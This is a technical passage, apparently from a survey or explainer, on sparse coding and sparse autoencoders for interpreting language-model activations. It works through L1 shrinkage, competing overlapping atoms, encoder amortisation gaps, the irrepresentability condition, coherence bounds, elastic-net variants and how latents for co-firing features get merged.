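The loss is lowest when an atom of length c with reading r contributes y = max(r − λ/c, 0), so making the atom longer has the same effect as lowering λ. With λ = 0.2 and an atom of length 1, readings of 1 and 0.15 give contributions of 0.8 and 0. With an atom of length 10, the contributions are 0.98 and 0.13, although the activations are only 0.098 and 0.013. If nothing limited the lengths, the penalty would approach zero, and the codes would be hardly sparser than with no penalty.

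There are several ways to limit the lengths of the atoms. Olshausen and Field adjusted each atom's length during training so that all the weights had equal variance. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length at 1. At first they reset it after every training step, but this conflicted with their optimiser, Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. They then removed the part of the gradient that points along the atom before taking each step, which lowered the loss slightly.

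### How overlapping atoms compete

Expanding the squared error shows how latents affect each other. Let aᵢ = dᵢ·x be the reading of the input along atom i. Then

½‖x − Dz‖² = ½‖x‖² − Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ + ½ zᵀDᵀDz

The matrix DᵀD contains the dot product of every pair of atoms. Since the atoms have length 1, its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries are cosines. Adding the penalty and separating the diagonal from the rest gives

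loss = ½‖x‖² + Σᵢ (½zᵢ² − aᵢzᵢ + λzᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ) zᵢzⱼ

The first sum has one term per latent. The second has one term per pair of latents and comes entirely from the reconstruction error. Having both latents in a pair active adds to the loss when the cosine between their atoms is positive, because the atoms partly duplicate each other, and reduces the loss when the cosine is negative.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the activation of each active latent:

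zᵢ = aᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) zⱼ − λ

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the latent stays off. Without the middle term, this is the soft-thresholding rule for a single latent. The middle term subtracts the part of the reading that other active latents explain, so latents with similar directions inhibit one another even though the penalty applies to each latent separately.

Suppose two atoms, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), have a cosine of 0.5, and let λ = 0.1. The input is x = d₁, so only the first feature is present. The readings are a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, where a₂ is nonzero because the atoms overlap. The exact solution has z₁ = 0.9. Subtracting the first feature's contribution from the second reading leaves 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so z₂ = 0.

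We can find this solution by applying the formula repeatedly. We start with both latents at zero, and in each round we compute both activations from the previous round's values, replacing negative results with zero.

| Round | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the first round there is no inhibition yet, so the second latent comes on by mistake. It then inhibits the first latent too much, and the two settle after a few more rounds. (For other dictionaries, the changes in each round may have to be smaller for the activations to settle.)

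Olshausen and Field computed their codes with an equation that contains this inhibition. They observed that when patterns overlap, the sparseness cost selects those that describe the image best. Their longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), adds that the code is therefore not a linear function of the image. In 2008, Rozell and colleagues implemented this competition as a network called the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). Each unit receives its reading aᵢ as input, and each active unit inhibits the others in proportion to its activation and the cosine between their atoms. Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2012), in *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, describe LCA as an efficient way to solve sparse approximation problems.

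The inhibition depends only on the atoms' directions and the current activations. If two atoms are perpendicular, neither latent inhibits the other, even when their features always fire together or one implies the other. If no third atom overlaps with them, soft thresholding gives their exact code, and an SAE's encoder can compute it in one pass. The encoder's limits therefore don't explain why an SAE merges two such features.

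### What a single pass can and cannot repair

The simplest SAE encoder is a tied encoder, which uses the decoder's weights. It applies the single-latent rule to each atom and ignores the overlaps. For x = d₁ it gives z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 0.4, which is the first row of the table. The false activation of z₂ raises the loss to 0.195, about twice the 0.095 of the exact code. A TopK encoder with k = 1 would keep only the correct latent here, but with k = 2 it would keep both.

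Training can do better if the encoder's weights can differ from the decoder's. In this example, the encoder vectors e₁ = (1, −0.58) and e₂ = (0, 1.15) each have a dot product of 1 with their own atom and 0 with the other, so the pre-activations equal the true feature values whichever features are present. The vector e₁ is rotated 30° from d₁, away from d₂.

Trained SAEs do something similar. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Their atoms pointed in similar directions, but their encoder vectors were further apart, which helped to keep the latents from responding to each other's inputs. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported that in an SAE he had trained on another one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder vector and its atom was only 0.5.

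This repair gets harder as atoms become more alike. For the nearly parallel pair in the first section, with a cosine of 0.96, the exact code at λ = 0.1 is (0.9, 0) when x = d₁ and (0, 0.9) when x = d₂. The two inputs are only 0.28 apart, so an encoder vector must have a length of at least 0.9/0.28, or about 3.2, for its output to fall from 0.9 to 0 between them. Weights this large also amplify noise and interference from other features. Chaudhry and colleagues argue more generally that the exact code can change more sharply with the input when the dictionary is more coherent, which makes the code harder for a shallow encoder to approximate.

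Once atoms outnumber dimensions, no choice of encoder weights gives the correct outputs for every input. Consider the three arrows at 120° to one another in a plane, and suppose that each feature has strength 0 or 1 and at most two are present. The first latent should output 1 both for x = d₁ and for x = d₁ + d₂. Adding d₂ must therefore leave its pre-activation unchanged, so its encoder vector must be perpendicular to d₂ and, by the same reasoning, to d₃. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and it would make the latent give the same output for every input. The argument also applies to TopK and JumpReLU encoders, since they pass on an active latent's pre-activation unchanged.

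With λ = 0.1, the exact code is (0.9, 0, 0) for x = d₁ and (0.8, 0.8, 0) for x = d₁ + d₂. Both codes have the right latents active, with some shrinkage. A tied encoder gives (0.9, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0), so it activates the same latents, but at half the exact values for the second input. The atoms here have negative cosines, so each active latent raises the other in the exact solution, and the encoder's single pass omits this effect.

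### How much accuracy the encoder loses

An SAE learns one function, the encoder, that produces a code for any input, so the computation spent finding codes is shared across all inputs. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes the encoder returns and the best sparse codes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, a paper from October 2026, gives two conditions for a gap of zero. The encoder must be expressive enough to return an optimal code for every input, and training must find such an encoder.

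*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot meet the first condition when features outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active together. This holds even when the features are sparse enough for an exact method to recover them. The proof generalizes the three-arrow argument. If the encoder is right about every single feature and every pair, the product of its weights and the dictionary must have as many independent rows as there are features, which is impossible in a space with fewer dimensions. This is a worst-case result because it requires the encoder to be right for every allowed code. An encoder could still be nearly right on most of the inputs that actually occur, so experiments are needed to determine how much the gap matters.

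In their main experiments, O'Neill and colleagues use 16 features that share 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 active on each input. They score the codes by the average correlation between each true feature's values and the activations of its matching latent.

- When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder. Optimising the code separately for each input scored highest.
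- When each method had to learn the dictionary as well, sparse coding (solving for each code, as in step 1) scored over 10% higher than the SAE. Its atoms were about 10% more accurate too.

They chose the active features at random, so these experiments measure the effect of overlap in direction and not of co-firing or implication.

The results on a real language model were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 Small, using an SAE encoder, an encoder with a hidden layer, and LCA. They had GPT-4o write an explanation for each of 500 latents per method, then tested how well the explanation predicted which new examples would activate the latent. The median score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and LCA, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. LCA should have beaten the SAE if more accurate codes were enough to make latents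 interpretable, but O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned LCA for a problem of this size, and they think its low score probably reflects poor training.

These results are relevant to the worry that a stronger method might find features the model cannot use. Bricken and colleagues had argued that an SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the language model, so the two should be about as good at extracting features. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because many rounds of attention and other processing produce the activations in a transformer. Their interpretability scores don't settle the disagreement, because a feature can be easy to explain and still have no effect on what the model does next. A better test would change the feature and look for a change in the model's output.

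### Solving for every code

An SAE encoder's errors also affect the atoms, because training uses the codes to update them, so computing better codes after training is not enough. In the example with x = d₁ and a cosine of 0.5, suppose that both atoms already match their features. With the exact code (0.9, 0), the remaining error points along d₁, so the update leaves d₁ unchanged after rescaling. With the tied encoder's code (0.9, 0.4), the reconstruction contains too much of d₂, so the update rotates d₁ away from d₂ and away from the feature it matched.

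*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that such imperfect inference could help explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) test a similar idea in *Beyond SAEs*. They first used artificial data in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active features per input, to measure how much the encoder contributes to the errors. After training each SAE, they kept its dictionary and solved for the codes again. The table shows their results when all features are equally common. The dictionary score is the average cosine between true and learned atoms, and the code scores are average correlations with the true activations.

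| SAE | True features | Dictionary score | Code score, encoder | Code score, solved again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
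| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

When the dictionary is accurate, solving for the codes again with the same atoms removes most of the error in the codes, because that error comes mainly from the encoder. This does more than correct for shrinkage, since multiplying all of a latent's activations by the same number doesn't change a correlation. Solving again barely helps when the dictionary is poor.

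Choi and colleagues therefore use no encoder in their method, ConSDL, and solve for the codes throughout training. For each input, ConSDL minimises the L1 objective by repeated gradient steps and soft thresholding, then recalculates the active latents' activations without the penalty to undo the shrinkage. It updates the dictionary using these corrected codes, with an extra term that makes very similar atoms less likely to be active together. ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings tested, which included 12,288 features and very unequal frequencies.

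A language model has no list of true features to check against, so Choi and colleagues trained each method three times from different random starts and compared the results, using two image models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The average cosine between matched atoms was 0.84 for ConSDL, 17.6% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The advantage was larger for the codes, whose correlation between runs was 0.78, 13.3% above the best SAE. Agreement between runs accompanied accuracy on the artificial data, but it is weaker evidence than a direct check, because every run may merge two features in the same way if the objective favours merging them.

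Replacing the encoder does not make the plain L1 objective reliable, because the shrinkage from the L1 penalty can damage the dictionary even when the codes are close to exact. For the largest dictionary on Pythia-160M, which had 12,288 atoms, Choi and colleagues also tried solving for the codes without their other two changes, a shrinkage correction and an extra term. In that test, 9,767 atoms never became active, and matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine of 0.29. Correcting the shrinkage before each dictionary update left no inactive atoms and raised the cosine to 0.84, but 3,191 atoms were near-duplicates of others. Adding the extra term removed the duplicates, and the cosine fell slightly to 0.81.

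ConSDL's larger dictionaries also contained more specific atoms. On one image model, an atom for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six atoms in a dictionary four times as wide, for things like fur, tails and puppies. The ReLU and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same general atom at both sizes. The six atoms had cosines of around 0.5 with each other and were often active on the same images. They could be separate features that the SAEs had merged, or one feature that ConSDL had split, and we can't tell which from agreement between runs.

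Solving for every code also slows training, and Choi and colleagues have not tested ConSDL on models with billions of parameters. In their artificial data, as in that of O'Neill and colleagues, features fire independently of one another. The near-perfect recovery therefore shows that solving for each code can handle many slightly overlapping directions, but not how well it works when features tend to fire together or when one feature implies another.

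## Features whose directions overlap

When feature directions overlap, an L1 penalty can activate the wrong latents even if every atom matches a feature and the encoder finds the lowest-loss code for each input. Under these conditions, if only one feature is present and there is no noise, the penalty selects the right atom however similar the others are. Mistakes can occur when several features are present, because the atom of an absent feature may overlap a little with each of them, and these overlaps add up.

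### A third atom that overlaps with two active ones

Let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular, with both features present at strengths well above λ. If only their two latents are on, soft thresholding leaves each activation short by λ. The residual, the part of x that the reconstruction misses, is then

r = x − Dz = λd₁ + λd₂

Switching on another latent j by a small amount reduces the reconstruction error at a rate of dⱼ·r and adds to the penalty at a rate of λ. The latent therefore stays off as long as dⱼ·r is no larger than λ. If a third atom has cosine c with both active atoms, its reading of the residual is 2cλ:

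- at c = 0.4 the reading is 0.8λ, and the third latent stays off;
- at c = 0.6 the reading is 1.2λ, and the third latent wrongly switches on.

The limit is c = 0.5 for every λ, so tuning the penalty doesn't help. The failure would be hard to predict from a list of pairwise cosines, because a cosine of 0.6 is harmless when only one of the two features is present.

With both strengths at 1 and λ = 0.1, the best code for c = 0.6 is (0.857, 0.857, 0.071). The false activation, 0.071, is small, and a smaller λ would shrink it further.

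The error can be much larger when atoms outnumber dimensions. Take four atoms in three dimensions: d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) and d₄ = (0.6, 0.6, −0.53). No two of them have a cosine above 0.6. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0.8, then x = (1, 0.8, 0). At λ = 0.1, keeping only the correct latents gives (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0), with a loss of 0.17. The L1 solution is (0.17, 0, 0.61, 0.61), with a loss of 0.146. Its two strongest latents represent features that are absent, and the latent for the second feature is off. A smaller λ doesn't fix this, because the exact code (0.2, 0, 0.67, 0.67), which uses the same three latents, has an L1 norm of 1.53, compared with 1.8 for the true code. Minimising L0 among exact codes would select the true one, which uses two atoms instead of three.

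### The irrepresentability condition

Overlap between active atoms also affects how much their activations shrink. Suppose two active atoms have cosine c, and each activation falls short by s. The residual is s(d₁ + d₂), and its dot product with either atom is s(1 + c). At the minimum this equals λ, so each activation shrinks by λ/(1 + c). The shrinkage is 0.67λ at a cosine of 0.5 and 2λ at −0.5. This is why two of the three arrows at 120° had activations of 0.8 at λ = 0.1.

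For a larger set of active atoms, let G be the matrix of their dot products with one another, and let **1** be a column of ones, one for each active atom. The shortfalls are the entries of λG⁻¹**1**. For an inactive atom j, let cⱼ be the column of its dot products with the active atoms. Its reading of the residual is λcⱼᵀG⁻¹**1**, so it stays off with some margin if

cⱼᵀG⁻¹**1** < 1

This is the non-negative version of the irrepresentable condition, which Zhao and Yu (2006) named in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. The entries of G⁻¹cⱼ are the weights on the active atoms that best approximate the inactive atom, and the condition requires them to sum to less than 1. In the example with c = 0.6, the best approximation to d₃ is 0.6d₁ + 0.6d₂, so the weights sum to 1.2 and the condition fails. When coefficients can be negative, the vector of their signs replaces **1**, and the absolute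 value of the result must be below 1.

Zhao and Yu proved that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right variables as observations accumulate. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) gives a version without noise, which is closer to the problem of finding the code for one activation vector. The true coefficients must also be larger than their shortfalls, or the lasso drops them.

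In one of Zhao and Yu's simulations, the third of three variables was two thirds of the first plus two thirds of the second, plus a little noise. Only the first two affected the outcome. When their coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the third variable first and never removed it. When they were −2 and 3, their contributions partly cancelled, and a suitable λ excluded the third variable. SAE activations can't be negative, so this cancellation is possible only when some of the cosines are negative.

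When only one atom is active, the condition is that its cosine with every other atom is below 1. The nearly parallel pair from the first section, with a cosine of 0.96, satisfies it because the two features never fire together. But the margin is only 0.04λ. A disturbance of about λ/7 in the direction that distinguishes the two atoms is enough to switch on the wrong latent, whereas switching on a perpendicular atom takes a disturbance of λ. In a network with superposition, weak activity from other features could cause such a disturbance.

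Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices of each size to see how often the condition holds. The cosines in these matrices have the same distribution as the cosines between random directions in a space with as many dimensions as atoms, so we can read the results as describing atoms with random directions in that space.

| Atoms and dimensions | 1/8 of atoms active | 1/4 active | 1/2 active |
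|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are somewhat pessimistic for SAEs, because they use the two-sided condition and SAEs usually activate a much smaller share of their latents. For 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions with 16 active, each inactive atom's sum has a standard deviation of about 0.26. By a rough calculation, over nine in ten active sets then satisfy the condition for all 1,008 inactive atoms. The L1 penalty can therefore still work in random dictionaries with a modest amount of superposition.

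### Bounds based on coherence

Checking the irrepresentability condition requires knowing which atoms are active. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, derived a guarantee that depends only on the dictionary. Let μ be its coherence, here the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. Basis pursuit, which minimises the L1 norm among exact codes, recovers every code with m active atoms if

m < ½(1/μ + 1)

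For two active atoms, the bound requires μ to be below 1/3. The third atom's cosine of 0.4 exceeds this limit, although L1 still gave the right answer. The bound is stricter than that example requires because it also covers the case where the active atoms have a cosine of −μ with each other. Each active coefficient then shrinks by λ/(1 − μ), and the third atom's inner product with the residual rises to 2μλ/(1 − μ), which reaches λ at μ = 1/3.

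The same guarantee applies to orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method without an L1 penalty. It selects the atom with the largest reading, refits the coefficients of the atoms selected so far, and repeats on the residual. For x = d₁ + d₂ and c = 0.6, the readings are 1, 1 and 1.2, so it selects the false atom first. A TopK encoder that uses the decoder's weights would also rank the false atom first, so replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed number of active features doesn't necessarily avoid this error.

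Coherence bounds are often too conservative to be useful for a real dictionary. Any set of 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions has a coherence of at least about 0.054, so the bound can guarantee recovery of at most nine active atoms. Random directions would have a largest cosine of around 0.3, which reduces the guarantee to two atoms. The earlier estimate for 16 active atoms was much more favourable because it was based on typical active sets, while the bound depends on the most similar pair in the dictionary.

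Tropp's cumulative coherence, μ₁(m), is less sensitive to a single pair. It is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and m others, and the condition μ₁(m − 1) + μ₁(m) < 1 guarantees recovery. In one of Tropp's examples, the atoms are decaying pulses with different starting times, and the cosine between two pulses falls geometrically with the gap between them. If neighbouring pulses have a cosine of 0.15, the simple bound guarantees recovery of up to three active atoms, but the cumulative condition guarantees it for any number because the cosines with distant pulses are negligible.

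These guarantees apply to inputs that the dictionary can reproduce exactly. *Just Relax* (Tropp, 2006) extended the theory to noisy inputs and the penalised loss, and its corrigendum (Tropp, 2009) closed a gap in a proof.

### False activations after the condition fails

A code can contain false activations and still be close to the true code. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that the lasso's coefficients can converge to the true values even when the irrepresentability condition fails. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review, recommends the lasso as a filter because it tends to keep the relevant variables along with some irrelevant ones, which a second step can remove.

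*Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) suggests two such second steps, both of which need much weaker conditions than irrepresentability. One is to discard small coefficients and recalculate the rest. In the three-atom code (0.857, 0.857, 0.071), this removes the last activation and restores the other two to 1. The other is the adaptive lasso, which Zou introduced in 2006. It works much like the reweighted L1 method described earlier.

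Neither repair works for the four-atom code (0.17, 0, 0.61, 0.61), because its false activations are the largest. Discarding small coefficients would remove the one correct latent, and reweighting would lower the penalty on the false ones. Both repairs work only when the first solution is already fairly accurate.

Zhao and Yu attribute the lasso's selection errors to shrinkage. When the condition fails, irrelevant variables overlap enough with the relevant ones to replace part of what the penalty removed. In the three-atom example, shrinkage alone creates the residual λd₁ + λd₂, and the false latent reconstructs part of it. Reducing the shrinkage of strong activations can therefore correct some selection errors as well as the activation strengths.

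### The elastic net

The L1 code for the nearly parallel pair, as noted earlier, changes abruptly between similar inputs. The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed in 2005, reduces this instability by adding a squared term:

loss = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ zᵢ²

If two atoms are identical, the codes (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) all have the same loss under L1 alone. The squared penalty that the elastic net adds is smallest, for a given sum, when the two activations are equal, so the elastic net's only solution is an even split.

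The same preference remains when the atoms differ slightly. For the pair with a cosine of 0.96, with λ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.05, the exact codes are:

| Input | L1 code | Elastic net code |
|---|---|---|
| x = d₁ | (0.9, 0) | (0.57, 0.28) |
| x = d₂ | (0, 0.9) | (0.28, 0.57) |

For inputs 0.28 apart, the L1 codes differ by 1.27 and the elastic net codes by 0.40. The elastic net code should therefore be easier for a single-pass encoder to approximate, but it has nonzero coefficients for both features when only one is present.

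Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, for fixed λ₂, the distance between two elastic net codes is at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the distance between the inputs, however similar the atoms are. With λ₂ = 0.05, the limit is 1.58 times, and the ratio in the example is 1.43. Lowering this limit on the instability requires a larger squared penalty, which spreads activation across more latents.

### Adaptive elastic net SAEs

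Chaudhry and colleagues' adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE) combines the squared term with L1 weights that adapt during training. Latent i has the penalty λwᵢzᵢ + λ₂zᵢ². The weight wᵢ depends on how the latent's running average activation compares with a reference average, that of the most active 5% of latents. In the Llama experiment below, wᵢ is the square root of the reference average divided by the latent's own average, limited to between 0.01 and 10. A latent whose average is a quarter of the reference therefore has a weight of 2.

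The running average includes inputs on which the latent is off, so a rare feature gets a heavier penalty than a common one of the same strength. In places, Chaudhry and colleagues explain their results by saying that frequently active latents receive a larger penalty and underused ones a smaller one. Their formula does the opposite, so the reason for any improvement in the use of latents is uncertain.

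Each weight also applies to its latent on every input, regardless of which other latents are active. In the three-atom example, the third latent stays off if c(w₁ + w₂) ≤ w₃. If the third feature is common, with four times the average activation of the other two, its weight is half theirs, and the highest cosine at which its latent stays off falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the third feature is rare, this limit rises. The weights can shift errors between common and rare features, but they can't penalise a particular combination of latents.

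According to a theorem in the same paper, an idealised AEN-SAE finds the correct set of latents without the irrepresentability condition. This set contains every latent that corresponds to a real feature anywhere in the data, not just those that should be active on one input. In the limit the theorem considers, the L1 penalty on all these latents disappears. The reconstruction error and the squared term remain, and neither favours a code with few active latents.

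The first experiments used artificial data in 256 dimensions, made from 1,024 atoms with 16 active per input. Each atom mixed an independent random direction with a direction shared by all atoms, in proportions set by a coherence parameter ρ. At ρ = 0, all the methods reconstructed the data about equally well. At ρ = 0.9, plain L1 SAEs produced either dense codes with heavy shrinkage or degenerate codes, depending on the settings.

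Zhao and Yu proved that a dictionary with equal positive cosines satisfies the irrepresentability condition, although Chaudhry and colleagues say that high coherence violates it. With 16 active atoms and every cosine at 0.9, the sum for an inactive atom is 14.4/14.5, or 0.993, just below the limit of 1. The cosines in the artificial dictionary vary slightly at random, which is probably enough to push some sums above that limit. The small margin therefore matters more here than the high average cosine.

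In the comparisons below, a dead latent is one that never activated during the measurement period, and explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. The Pythia 70M SAEs had 4,096 latents for 512 dimensions, and the Llama 3.1 8B SAEs had 131,072 latents for 4,096 dimensions.

| Data | Approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
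|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, ρ = 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Artificial, ρ = 0.9 | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

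AEN-SAEs did better on both measures for the artificial data, but not for the language models. On Llama with about 128 active latents, the AEN-SAE had roughly 80,000 live latents and TopK about 26,000, yet TopK explained much more of the variance. Chaudhry and colleagues also left out the auxiliary loss that practitioners often add to revive dead latents, so TopK might have fewer of them in practice. They didn't evaluate whether people could interpret the latents, so a higher share of live latents doesn't establish that the AEN-SAE separated more features.

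Plain L1 SAEs on Pythia 70M lost about 25% of the magnitude with around 22 active latents. This figure comes from the ratio of the reconstruction's summed absolute coordinates to the original's. It doesn't directly measure how much each latent shrank, because leaving a feature out of the reconstruction can also lower the ratio. TopK doesn't penalize activation size, but with 128 active latents its ratio was still 0.954, compared with 0.876 for the AEN-SAE.

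### Coherent atoms and coherent features

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the failures on language models to strong correlations between features, which they say make the dictionary coherent. They measure coherence by the cosines between learned atoms, which vary with the training method. On Pythia 70M, with about 32 active latents, the 90th-percentile coherence was 0.33 for TopK and 0.63 for the AEN-SAE. On Llama, with about 128 active latents, it was 0.44 for TopK and 0.22 for the AEN-SAE. Both methods were applied to the same language model features, so for each model at least one of the two dictionaries must misrepresent how much those features overlap.

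One possible cause is duplication. As Shi and colleagues note, an SAE can split one feature into several latents, whose atoms may then be very similar even if separate features don't overlap. The highest cosine in the TopK dictionaries for Llama was 1.000, so at least two atoms were practically identical. Dead latents also make the percentiles harder to interpret. They receive little or no training, so their atoms may still point in nearly random directions, which have small cosines. When 80% of a dictionary is dead, the 90th percentile could correspond to a typical live latent, but with 39% dead it would correspond to one of the more coherent live latents.

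Superposition alone doesn't require cosines this large either. For 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is about 0.015. Real features may still overlap much more than this, as related words did in the small networks of Prieto and colleagues, but the learned atoms don't show how much.

A dictionary can be coherent even when the underlying features are perpendicular. If training adds a composed atom halfway between d₁ and d₂, that atom has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The two cosines sum to 1.41, above the limit of 1, so when both features are present at equal strength, the L1 code uses the composed atom instead of the two correct ones. Training is more likely to produce such an atom if the two features often fire together.

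## Features that fire together

The examples so far have mostly used a fixed dictionary, but the atoms are also learned during training. When two features appear in the same input, an atom that represents both lowers the L1 penalty. The penalty therefore encourages combined atoms even if the features fire independently. How much this distorts the learned features depends on how many latents the SAE has and how often each feature appears without the other.

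### One activation instead of two

Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular feature directions of length 1, and an input contains both features at strength 1, so x = f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one atom per feature needs two activations of 1, which add 2λ to the loss. But x has length √2, so a composed atom halfway between the features, (f₁ + f₂)/√2, reproduces it with a single activation of √2. This lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ with no reconstruction error. If we allow for shrinkage, the loss at λ = 0.1 is 0.190 with separate atoms and 0.136 with the composed one.

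Penalising the number of active latents (L0) instead of the sum of their activations (L1) would not remove the incentive, because the composed latent also reduces L0 from 2 to 1. But L1 favours composed latents in some cases where L0 does not. If the feature strengths are 2 and 1, the exact code with the lowest L1 uses the composed latent at √2 and the first feature's latent at 1. Two latents are still active, but their activations sum to 2.41 instead of 3.

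Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued from this saving that SAEs may not find the features a network uses. The argument has four steps:

1. When two features often occur together, a latent for the combination gives a sparser code than two separate latents.
2. The encoder can learn to switch this latent on only for the combination, and to switch the two single latents off.
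3. The number of latents is limited, so the composed latent may take the place of a latent for a rarer feature, which the SAE then misses entirely.
4. Adding latents may not help, because training can use them for further combinations.

The calculation above is the first step. For the second, a commenter on Till's post gave working encoder weights. Let a and b be the components of the input along f₁ and f₂. With atoms of length 1, the three latents can be ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(√2(a + b − 1)). The first feature alone gives (1, 0, 0), the second alone gives (0, 1, 0), and both together give (0, 0, √2), as required.

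These weights rely on every feature having strength 1. If the first feature appears alone at strength 2, the composed latent fires incorrectly. No other weights fix this, because f₁ + f₂ is the midpoint between 2f₁ and 2f₂. A latent's pre-activation at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends, so a latent that is inactive at both ends is also inactive at the midpoint. When strengths vary this much, a single-pass encoder cannot have a latent that fires only for the combination. Till initially avoids this by assuming that the two features appear together in roughly fixed proportions.

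If the proportions vary, Till expects a wide SAE to learn several composed latents, one for each common mixture. We can calculate how much these would reduce the L1 penalty if the codes reconstruct x exactly. Suppose the direction of x is equally likely to be anywhere between f₁ and f₂. With atoms only at f₁ and f₂, the activations add up to 27% more than the length of x on average, and no exact code can add up to less than that length. One atom halfway between them reduces the excess to 5.5%, and three evenly spaced atoms between them reduce it to 1.3%. The first composed latent therefore removes about four fifths of the excess, and later ones remove much less.

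### What else a latent could represent

A latent used for a composed atom can't be used for another feature. Suppose an SAE already has atoms for f₁ and f₂ and room for one more. It could add the composed atom, or an atom for a third feature, perpendicular to both, that fires at strength 1 on a fraction q of inputs. Each time the third feature fires, it adds ½ to the loss if it has no atom and λ − ½λ² if it has one, so the atom reduces the loss by ½(1 − λ)². The table compares this reduction with the one from the composed atom.

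| λ | Saved each time the pair fires, composed atom | Saved each time the third feature fires, its own atom | p₁₁/q above which the composed atom saves more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.490 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.405 | 7.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.131 | 0.245 | 1.9 |

So the third step of Till's argument is correct under these assumptions if the third feature is rare enough. Two independent features that each fire on 10% of inputs fire together on 1%. At λ = 0.1, an atom for this pair reduces the loss more than an atom for any feature that fires on fewer than about one input in 760. A smaller λ lowers this cutoff, but Till doubts that any value of λ gives sparse codes without favouring combinations.

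Two features never fire together more often than either one fires, so an SAE is less likely to replace a common feature's latent with one for a pair that includes it. A toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* (2024) used four perpendicular features that fired independently, one on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and an SAE with four latents recovered all four. The most common pair fired on only 1.25% of inputs, so replacing a feature's latent with one for that pair would have raised the loss at every λ in the table. The experiment's L1 coefficient was 0.00003, much smaller than the values in the table.

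### Two latents for two features

If an SAE has exactly two latents for two features, it has no room for a third atom, but training can still change the directions of the two it has. To see how far they move, keep d₁ equal to f₁ and tilt d₂ from f₂ towards f₁ by a small angle θ, measured in radians:

d₂ = f₂ cos θ + f₁ sin θ

Both features have strength 1 when present, and we use the lowest-loss code for each input. The tilt then has three effects:

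- **Both features present, probability p₁₁.** The tilted atom supplies part of f₁, so the first latent needs less activation. Without shrinkage, the activations would add up to about 2 − θ instead of 2. Allowing for shrinkage, the loss is about λ(2 − θ) − λ²(1 − θ), which is lower than before by λ(1 − λ)θ.
- **Only f₂ present, probability p₀₁.** The atom no longer points exactly at the feature, and its reading falls from 1 to cos θ, or about 1 − ½θ². The first latent can't correct the error because that would take a negative activation. The loss rises by about ½(1 − λ)θ².
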